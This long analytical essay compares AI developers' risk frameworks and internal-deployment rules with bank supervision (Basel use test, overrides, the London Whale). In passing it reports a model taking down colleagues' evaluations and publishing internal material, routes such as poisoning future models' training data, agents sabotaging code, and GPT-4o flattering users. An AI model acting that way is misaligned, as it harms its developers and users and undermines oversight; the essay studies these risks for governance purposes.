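| First or wider internal use | An analysis, if the company determines that the model's misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly | Within 30 days of the determination |
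| Internal deployment between reports, in retrospect | For models in scope, how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable | Next risk report |
| Public release of a significantly more capable model | An analysis of that model | On release |
| Public release of any other model | No separate analysis | Covered in the next risk report |
| Changing safeguards | Noteworthy departures from what the last report described | Generally the next risk report |
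| Withdrawing a model | No separate analysis | No deadline |

So almost every decision on the list can come before the report meant to explain it. For example, Anthropic published its August 2026 report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. If staff had started using a new model on 16 July, the next report could appear as late as 14 February 2027, about seven months later, and Anthropic would not have to review the decision to deploy until then. An off-cycle analysis would be due by 15 August if the company had determined on the first day that the risks were significantly higher, and by mid-October if it took two months to decide. If it never made that determination, it would not have to produce the analysis.

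The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* found that version 3.0 set no deadline for the determination, and version 3.4 still sets none. The post calculated that Anthropic could have met its 30-day limit for Mythos Preview only if it had made any such determination on or after about 8 March, 12 days after staff started using the model.

Anthropic has improved another part of the rule. It used to compare internal models with its public ones, and now compares them with any model whose risks it has analysed publicly. Several small upgrades can therefore add up to a significant one, because each new model is compared with the last one the company analysed. But after the company publishes a frank analysis of an alarming model, a successor that is not a significant upgrade may need no analysis of its own until the next report.

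These rules cover publication, and a company can assess a model long before it publishes anything. The policy makes an officer responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments, but it does not set out what an assessment must contain before staff can start using a model. Anthropic seems to have partly filled this gap in practice. It wrote that it would repeat the 24-hour review for future models, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. The retrospective review in the next report cannot govern the original decision, but managers may decide more carefully if they know they will have to account for that decision, and the review could change what they do with the next model.

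System cards fill much of the gap for public releases, since Anthropic can use them to provide the analysis it must provide for a significantly more capable model. They are less useful for the weeks before release, because their tests are normally run on the final version of the model, while staff have been working with earlier versions. Nearly all the Mythos Preview incidents involved earlier versions. A model that stays inside the company would not ordinarily have a system card.

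A system card can also rely on an earlier assessment. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model. Such a comparison is quick and reasonable, but it is only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model. It also does not show whether the new model will have the same safeguards and users.

### One verdict and many choices

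Even a timely report may be too general to help with a particular decision. A company-wide judgement that risk is "low" would be less detailed than Solvency II requires insurers' models to be. Suppose a developer's total risk is 10 in arbitrary units, with 8 from internal research use, 1 from a public chat service and 1 from access for selected partners. Closing the chat service would reduce the total to 9, and the company might rate both totals "low". The manager deciding whether to close the service needs to know how much risk it adds, and can't work that out from the total.

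In its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also examined six routes by which a misaligned model might do serious harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models. In the August report, the company argued that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. This implies that, for misalignment, decisions about internal use deserve at least as much scrutiny as the decision to release.

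thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a broad capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line. The index alone would have given little reason to treat Model 2 differently, but someone deciding whether to let it run AI research would have wanted the test score.

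A report organised by threat can still leave out decisions that staff face every week. For example, Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage access controls. To decide whether to grant that permission, a manager would need to know how it would change the risk along each route. An assessment of the model as already deployed doesn't provide that information, just as an insurer's current risk profile doesn't show how a takeover would change it.

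### The case for a shorter list

A developer could reasonably object that requiring an assessment for every decision would produce many bad assessments. In 2024, Anthropic moved from comprehensive evaluations every three months to a slower schedule, explaining that the old one forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, and no developer will write that much each time an engineer connects a model to another tool.

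Delay is also a drawback. When Anthropic (2025) piloted a full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finalised the report on 26 October, 67 days later. If the company had needed the same time before letting staff use Mythos Preview, internal use would have begun on 2 May, more than three weeks after it announced the model. The pilot was a first attempt and included outside review, so a practised team might be quicker. But a developer that waits while its competitors don't may fall behind, and Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful companies stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

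A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that some of the evidence comes only from use. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its judgement about automated research in the February 2026 risk report mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. Staff can't answer such a survey about a model they have never used. Similarly, monitored internal use exposed the worst of Mythos Preview's behaviour, which a day of dedicated testing had missed. Banning all internal use until the assessment was complete would cut off some of the information the assessment needs.

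These objections are strong against requiring a full report at every step, but they don't justify waiting until public release to begin assessments. A developer can learn from internal use without giving a new model full access to its systems. It could begin with a small group and few permissions, monitor closely, and require a further finding before the model gets access to training data or security systems. Each assessment would be short and cover only the next step. The Basel Committee likewise gave more weight to use in important decisions.

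Developers need not write many of the longer reports either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes that developers write a risk report, including an argument for why deployment is safe, whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It suggests that they can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to write a report for Mythos Preview in February 2026 and arguably another for Model 2, but none for the intermediate versions that each improved only slightly on the last.

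## Thresholds, judgement and overrides

The right people can receive an assessment in time and still be free to ignore it. Developers tie findings to decisions in two ways. One is to commit in advance to a rule that if a model has capability X, the company will apply safeguard Y or wait until it can. The other is to rely on the judgement of named officers, who read the assessment, weigh it against everything else they know, and decide.

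Rules and judgement differ in the last term of the earlier formula, the chance that the company acts on a danger it has found. A company that keeps to its rule has set that chance close to one, and outsiders can see this before any danger appears. When officers use judgement, nobody knows the chance until they face a bad finding. But whoever writes a rule has to guess what the danger will look like, and Anthropic's framework left out hacking, the ability that led the company to hold back Claude Mythos Preview.

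Anthropic moved from the first system towards the second in February 2026, so its policy is a good place to compare them.

### Anthropic's rule

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in May 2025, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Every model started at ASL-2. A model needed both ASL-3 standards if it crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons. That threshold then covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones.

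Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to still apply. Otherwise, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised to pause training on any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

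The rule fixed what followed from a finding, but reaching the finding took judgement, because nobody had put a number on "far enough". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had made its case. They then had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, before going ahead.

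A footnote to the rule also allowed an exception. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI found that this exception had widened since the 2023 policy, which allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe.

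### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold for weapons, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it.

In one trial reported in Opus 4's system card, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The result is worrying, but writing a good plan is much easier than building a weapon, and the groups were small.

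Suppose the company had put the chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold at 30 per cent. Under a rule that requires stronger safeguards only once a model is shown to be over the threshold, it would have released the model with ordinary safeguards. Under a rule that requires them unless the model is shown to be below the threshold, it would have had to add filters for weapons questions and tighten its security. The second rule costs more, and at those odds the extra protection would be unnecessary seven times in ten. It makes sense where missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

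Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and judged that it did not need the stronger standards. The comparison is rough, but the two models received different findings and different safeguards, which is better evidence that an assessment governed a decision than most release records provide.

Two facts weaken it. The company had the safeguards ready, so the episode did not test the "or wait" half of the rule. Anthropic had also amended the rule eight days earlier. The one substantive change in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, was that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the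 few employees able to steal a model hardly changed it. That may well be right, but an examiner would still ask whether the company could have met the old wording on 22 May, and what it would have done if not.

### From requirement to recommendation

By early 2026 Anthropic was also finding it harder to show that new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. On 24 February, it removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, along with the requirement to make a detailed safety argument for any model that crossed it.

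The larger change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It defended this mainly with its argument against stopping alone while rivals carry on. According to GovAI, it also argued that the burdensome consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given it a reason not to do so. Many of the old requirements became "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic will promote but does not promise to follow alone.

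GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first disliked the change but later accepted much of it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote had already made the old commitment conditional. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to maintain a promise the company would break. By their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections did not change.

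The effect is largest at the top of the scale. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have required at least security able to stop state-level thieves. Version 3.4 makes security of roughly that strength a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, thorough logging and monitoring of its own AI development, systematic alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with external review. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold.

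Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They tell the board and the Trust promptly after they approve a report, whereas the old policy had them do so before acting. The board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in it, meaning an argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

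Requiring more senior approval for this argument is sensible because every company can make it at once. If five developers' models each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster, each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would only cut the total from five points to four. If all five accept the argument, the total stays at five. Anthropic therefore also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and to explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals.

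The safeguard has a gap, though. Someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy. The officer may therefore get to decide whether their own decision needs the board's approval. An officer or chief executive who wanted to avoid the board could simply put more weight on another argument.

Version 3.4 keeps some commitments in the old if-then form, but their conditions now include competitors' conduct. Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay will last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that case, it will match them or delay. Otherwise,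 the policy allows the company to pause but does not require it to.

Anthropic did pause, and in his essay of 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays that news reports have tended to treat as one. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes Amodei on two other decisions. Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

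The assessment seems to have worked as intended in the classifier decision, since the company found a specific weakness and held back specific products because of it. This happened nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The training delay is harder to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to any incident, and that the company may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The news reports give no measure of how much progress would be enough.

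### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) looks more like a rule. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

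OpenAI separates the people who assess risks from the people who decide on release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can advise approving a deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. If leadership rejects a recommendation, anyone looking for overrides can compare its decision with the group's advice.

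The framework's most drastic rule was incomplete. For each Critical threshold, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and a company can end such a halt by writing the standard. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

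The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because of its hacking ability. After early evidence in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company was meanwhile rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

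So the finding had expensive consequences. But OpenAI was deciding what the Critical level required when it already had a Critical model, which is the position Tim Kelly warned engineers about when he described the apologetic safety case. The company may have set the same requirements it would have set a year earlier, but nobody can check because it had not set any then.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, combines thresholds with judgement. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and uses early warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company must prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the model is released. For some levels, the same review applies to large-scale internal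 use.

All three companies allow themselves to adjust to what rivals do. OpenAI's clause is the most demanding. The company may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

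| | What a worrying finding triggers | Who decides | Room to adjust to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Set safeguards, or interim measures, or withdrawal and a pause in training | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and Trust first | Might lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Existing protections, the company's own safety plans and a published analysis; a delay only in set circumstances | The same two officers, who tell the board and Trust afterwards; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Strongest commitments depend on what rivals do |
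| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies a standard | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | May lower safeguards, with public notice, while staying above the rival |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A safety case before release, and before some internal use | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on other developers |

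### What banks must do with an override

A bank with a good rating model sometimes has reason to depart from it, for example when a borrower's finance director has just resigned. Basel II allows such overrides and regulates them. Under paragraph 428, a bank whose ratings rest on expert judgement must specify when and how far its officers may override a rating, and which officers may do so. A bank that uses statistical models must monitor the cases in which people overrode the rating, left out variables or altered inputs. It must name the staff responsible for approving these departures and track the performance of the overridden cases separately.

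Tracking exceptions separately lets a bank check its officers' judgement. Suppose officers approve 300 loans that the model rated too risky, with a predicted default rate of 4 per cent, or 12 loans. If only five default, the officers are using information that isn't in the model, and the bank should find out what it is. If 20 default, customers are persuading the officers to approve bad loans.

The part about altered inputs may be the most important in the paragraph. An officer who wants to lend to a weak borrower can overrule the rating openly or adjust the figures until the rating improves. If the officer adjusts the figures, the decision on file will agree with the assessment.

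An AI developer could copy most of the controls that banks place on overrides. It could list who may release a model against its assessors' advice, require written reasons, and keep a register. Tracking how overrides perform would work badly, because a developer might override an assessment only once in several years, and one release that ends without disaster gives almost no evidence of whether the override was wise. The developer would have to rely more on the written reasons than a bank does, and it could at least check them against later incidents, complaints and successful attacks on the safeguards.

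An override also requires a recommendation that can differ from the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, specialists draft the risk report, and then the same two officers approve both the report and the plans that follow from it. If the officers disagree with a draft, they can send it back, and the final report will match their decision. The board and the Trust also receive the internal comments on the draft, which may preserve some record of the disagreement. Without that record, the register of overrides would be empty even if the officers had often overruled the specialists.

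### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* is an unusually frank account of a release that went against its testers' views. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and could encourage anger or impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and published the post-mortem a week after the launch.

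Before the launch, the model had done well in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them had reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Its managers relied on the good test results over the staff's vague concerns and released the model, which OpenAI said was the wrong decision.

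Nobody broke a rule. The testers' impressions could not block a launch, so managers needed no exemption to go ahead, and the Preparedness Framework did not list flattery among its dangers. By the four conditions, the hands-on testing informed the decision but did not govern it. The good scores would seem to have governed it, because they came first and the decision followed them, but they measured the wrong thing. Users' approval may also have caused part of the problem, since OpenAI had added a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like flattery.

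OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. This gives judgement more weight against metrics. A bank examiner would normally worry about an officer's instinct overriding the model. Here the testers' instinct was better than the metrics, and a register that recorded only departures from the metrics would have missed the mistake because the launch followed them. If the company had also logged each tester's objection and how managers responded, the log would have contained one relevant and useful entry.

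### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had many numerical limits in 2012 but still lost at least $6.2 billion. The losses came from a portfolio of credit derivatives (contracts that pay out according to whether companies default) held by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the largest trades the London Whale. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

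The bank's main measure was value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. In January 2012 the investment office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the bank over its bank-wide limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. This was an override in the Basel sense, with a named approver and a record. The office's staff had justified the increase by saying that a new model would soon bring the figure down.

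The new model took effect at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This took the office from well over its limit to comfortably under it, although its trades were the same.

JPMorgan's own task force later found out how this had happened. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or about 4.8 per cent, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5 per cent. The error probably halved the model's volatility estimate. The bank's reviewers had approved the model on condition that the office automate the process, but it had not done so.

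Other measures still indicated high risk. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory levels in the first four months of the year, and by April one measure was more than ten times its limit. Another model, which the bank used for regulatory capital, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that number as "garbage". In May the bank went back to the old VaR model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

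JPMorgan could easily have shown that it used VaR. It set limits with the figure and reported it to senior managers and investors. This widespread use created pressure to make the figure more accurate, as the Basel Committee hoped, but also to make it lower. The people who built the new model worked for the office whose limit it relaxed. A firm constrained by a limit can keep to it, override it, or change how it measures risk, and changing the measurement leaves no exception for an auditor to find.

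An AI developer has the same options. It can release a model against its own threshold, revise the threshold, or adopt a new test that puts the model below it. Anthropic amended a rule eight days before releasing Opus 4, and OpenAI rewrote its framework around the time of Astra, so both companies changed their rules close to when they mattered. Neither company hid the change, and Anthropic's reason for its amendment has some force. In both cases, however, the relevant question for a supervisor is whether the company would have made the change if it had worked against the company's interests. JPMorgan failed to ask that question about its own change in January 2012.

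### Can judgement pass a use test?

The argument for a fixed rule is that outsiders can check whether it was followed. If finding X requires safeguard Y, a supervisor only has to check whether X was found and Y is in place. If officers are merely required to consider the assessment carefully, almost any decision complies, and the supervisor has to reconstruct what two or three people with a product to sell were thinking. The Nimrod team also considered its safety case, but it rated the fatal hazard tolerable. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

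However, numerical rules have worked less well than their clarity suggests. JPMorgan had limits on almost everything and breached them hundreds of times. GPT-4o's update passed every quantitative test. Anthropic used judgement to withhold Mythos Preview because of a danger its framework did not cover, and its delays of November 2026 came after it had dropped the promise that would have required them. A use test modelled on Basel also does not require a numerical rule, since risk assessments can play an essential role in a decision without being its only basis.

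However, the November delays are weaker evidence than they appear, because the company chose them and can end them when it likes. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and a delay can be both sincere and popular with investors. Still, a supervisor would learn more from a pause that harmed the company.

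The companies seem to want rules, provided that everyone has to follow them. Amodei has proposed that the government block new models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that progress past each threshold should require showing that safeguards are sufficient, according to Deutscher. This fits Anthropic's argument that its old rule failed because it was unilateral. It also suggests that Anthropic objected mainly to being bound alone.

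A workable middle between the two systems lets officers keep their discretion but requires them to exercise it where others can check it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for part of this: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The requirement leaves the verdict open, so nobody has to guess the danger in advance. On its own, though, it would let a company write a persuasive document for every run and never stop one.

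Judgement can meet the third condition, that a different finding would lead to a different choice, only if the officers say beforehand which findings would change their minds. They need not list every danger, and they could still depart from the list if they recorded why, as a loan officer can depart from a rating. The assessors should also sign their conclusion before the officers see it, so that if the two groups disagree, there is a separate record of each view. Any change to a test or threshold that alters which side of the threshold a model falls on should count as an override, and someone outside the team that benefits should approve it.

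Anthropic has said it may extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. If the company wrote down in December what would satisfy it, and gave the note to its board or an outside reviewer, anyone with access to the note could compare it in January with what the company found and did.

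## Whether use makes an assessment more accurate

A company could write down in December what would satisfy it, do exactly what the note required in January, and still be wrong about the danger. If the use test showed only that a firm was sincere, a supervisor would gain little from it. The Basel Committee expected more, and the argument in its newsletter comes down to four steps:

1. A bank that relies on its estimates suffers when they are wrong.
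2. It therefore keeps them accurate.
3. The supervisor receives the same estimates.
4. So the supervisor can trust them more than figures the bank produced only for the regulator.

### Who pays for a mistake

On the same $1 million loan with a true PD of 1 per cent, a bank that reports 0.5 per cent and also uses that figure to set its price loses $2,250 a year but holds about $22,300 less capital. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money because the bank's owners want a higher return than its depositors do. If the difference is 10 percentage points a year, the capital saving is worth about $2,230, which almost cancels the loss. If it is 15 points, the saving is worth about $3,340, so the bank gains by using the wrong figure, even in its own pricing.

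So using an estimate gives a bank a reason to make it accurate, but the capital rules give it a reason to understate risk, especially when it is short of capital. *The rollout of internal credit risk models* (Schlam and Woyand, 2023) reviews research consistent with this. Berg and Koziol found that weakly capitalised German banks on the IRB approach reported lower default probabilities than well-capitalised ones for comparable loans. Plosser and Santos found a similar bias in American syndicated loans, which several banks share, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates for the same borrower. Abbassi and Schmidt found that banks reported lower credit risk when they were carrying more risk in their trading, particularly if they were close to their capital limits. The use test was a condition of the IRB approach throughout and did not prevent this underreporting, though nobody knows how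 much worse the figures would have been without it.

An AI developer has less to lose than a bank from an optimistic error. A bank that lends too freely bears the defaults itself, but if a developer wrongly concludes that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the victims suffer most of the harm. Overestimating the danger costs the developer money at once, through delays, filters that annoy customers and sales lost to competitors. Letting the assessment govern release decisions therefore creates pressure on it, mostly to understate the danger.

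This matters for the "internal challenges" that the Committee told supervisors to look for. In a bank, lending officers complain when an estimated probability of default is too high, and whoever has to explain the loan losses complains when it was too low. At an AI company, product managers will readily complain that a filter blocks harmless requests, but nobody has a routine reason to complain that last month's estimate of catastrophic risk was too low, because no catastrophe occurred. A supervisor who borrows the Committee's idea should therefore check whether staff challenged the estimates for being too high or too low, since many challenges could mean that staff kept pushing for a lower estimate.

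The incentive works better for harms that fall on the company itself. When Claude Mythos Preview took down colleagues' evaluations and published internal material, it harmed Anthropic, which then had good reason to find out how its earlier review had missed the problem. A developer that relies on AI agents to write its code also has a commercial interest in knowing whether they sabotage it. That interest is only partial, because the company also gains speed by giving the agents more freedom.

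The assumption that the supervisor receives the same estimates a firm uses is also doubtful, even in banking. The Basel Committee let the two sets differ for good business reasons, but some differences are harder to excuse. One study of German banks found that their models underestimated defaults while their loan prices seemed to reflect the true risk. A supervisor has to check that the two sets match, because using the better set gives a bank no reason to share it.

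### What happened as banks extended their models

Schlam and Woyand's paper, published in the discussion series of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, provides some new evidence on whether use makes an assessment more accurate. Most regulators outside the United States let banks move to the IRB approach in stages. In the meantime, the rest of a bank's loans stayed under the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the risk weights. Schlam and Woyand used annual reports and regulatory disclosures to record by hand the share of loans that each bank's own models covered each year from 2007 to 2016. Their sample was 386 large European and American banks, about 170 of which used the IRB approach.

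Extending the models was expensive because banks had to pay consultants and rebuild computer systems. An older industry estimate put the full cost for a large bank at up to 0.05% of its assets, or $500 million for a bank with $1 trillion. Schlam and Woyand classed 45 banks as hesitant because their coverage stayed low and they made little progress. In a typical comparison, the hesitant banks' operating costs (excluding staff) grew about nine percentage points a year more slowly than those of similar banks, though the difference was not statistically significant in two of the seven versions of this comparison.

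The hesitant banks gave up little in return for this saving. A bank's capital requirement is based on its risk-weighted assets, a total adjusted for risk. Relative to the bank's size, this total fell as its models covered more loans, up to about 60 per cent of the loan book. Beyond that it stopped falling, and moving the last loans onto the models seems to have raised the requirement. The pattern suggests that banks started with the loans for which their own models reduced the requirement most, a practice the authors call "cherry-picking". They could not rule out more innocent explanations, such as the remaining loans being harder to model or supervisors not yet having approved the models.

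The results on accuracy favour the Basel Committee. Banks whose models covered more of their loans had a smaller share of bad loans, after allowing for their size, profits, appetite for risk and the state of the economy. They also seemed to foresee losses better, as measured by the gap between a bank's bad loans in one year and the money it had set aside the year before, each as a share of total lending. When coverage was ten percentage points higher, the gap was about half a point smaller, against an average of about five points.

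This is encouraging, but it measures how much of the loan book the models covered, not how far managers relied on them. To win approval, a bank also had to collect better data, hire specialists and regularly compare its forecasts with actual defaults. Any of these could have produced the improvement even if lending officers ignored the ratings. The forecasting measure is also crude, since managers have some choice about when to set money aside, and the authors call their evidence on risk management tentative. The study supports the IRB approach's rules as a package, but it can't separate the effect of the use test from the rest.

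The cherry-picking may be the more useful warning for AI. A developer could rely completely on its framework's assessments even if the framework left out the dangers that would be most awkward to assess. GovAI noted that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. GovAI guessed that the company no longer thought these risks likely to end in catastrophe. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to make its results look better, and six weeks later it withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. But a supervisor who examines only how a company uses its assessment won't notice what the assessment omits.

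### When a finding costs too much

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has argued the opposite of the Basel position. In GovAI's summary of his reasoning, a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds in Anthropic's old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that any model had crossed one, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky has described feeling enormous pressure on the company to find that its systems lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think it made unreasonable calls. One should discount his account a little because he was defending his own reform, but such pressure is also awkward for a company insider to admit.

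If Karnofsky is right, making estimates matter can make them less accurate. The Basel Committee wanted estimates to matter so that banks would care whether they were accurate, but once an estimate matters enough, people also care whether it is high or low.

Banks face a milder form of the same temptation, because the consequences of a bad finding increase gradually. On the $1 million loan, raising the PD from 0.9 to 1 per cent requires about $4,000 more capital, which is hardly worth disputing with the risk department. An AI developer with a single threshold may face no extra requirements for a model just below it but have to stop training a model just above it, so a small disagreement about the evidence can affect the company's future.

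In the earlier formula, a strict rule helps by raising the chance that the company acts on a danger it has found. But the rule can also put pressure on assessors to report fewer dangers, and it may then stop fewer dangerous releases than a softer rule would. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Under a strict rule, the company always acts on a finding of danger, but its assessors are under so much pressure that they report only 40 per cent of real dangers, so the assessment stops a dangerous release 4 per cent of the time. Under a softer rule, the company acts on only 60 per cent of findings, but assessors are under less pressure and report 80 per cent of real dangers, so the assessment stops a dangerous release 4.8 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and with slightly different ones the strict rule would do better. The example shows only that nobody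 can judge a rule by its strictness without knowing how it affects the people who apply it.

The escape clause in Anthropic's old policy created a similar problem. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then relied on the clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little to the risk from competitors' models, even when they added a lot.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an early test of whether assessments became franker once the company had removed its promise to pause. The company's policy sets its threshold for automated research at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described AI as making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, using figures in the private version,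 calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

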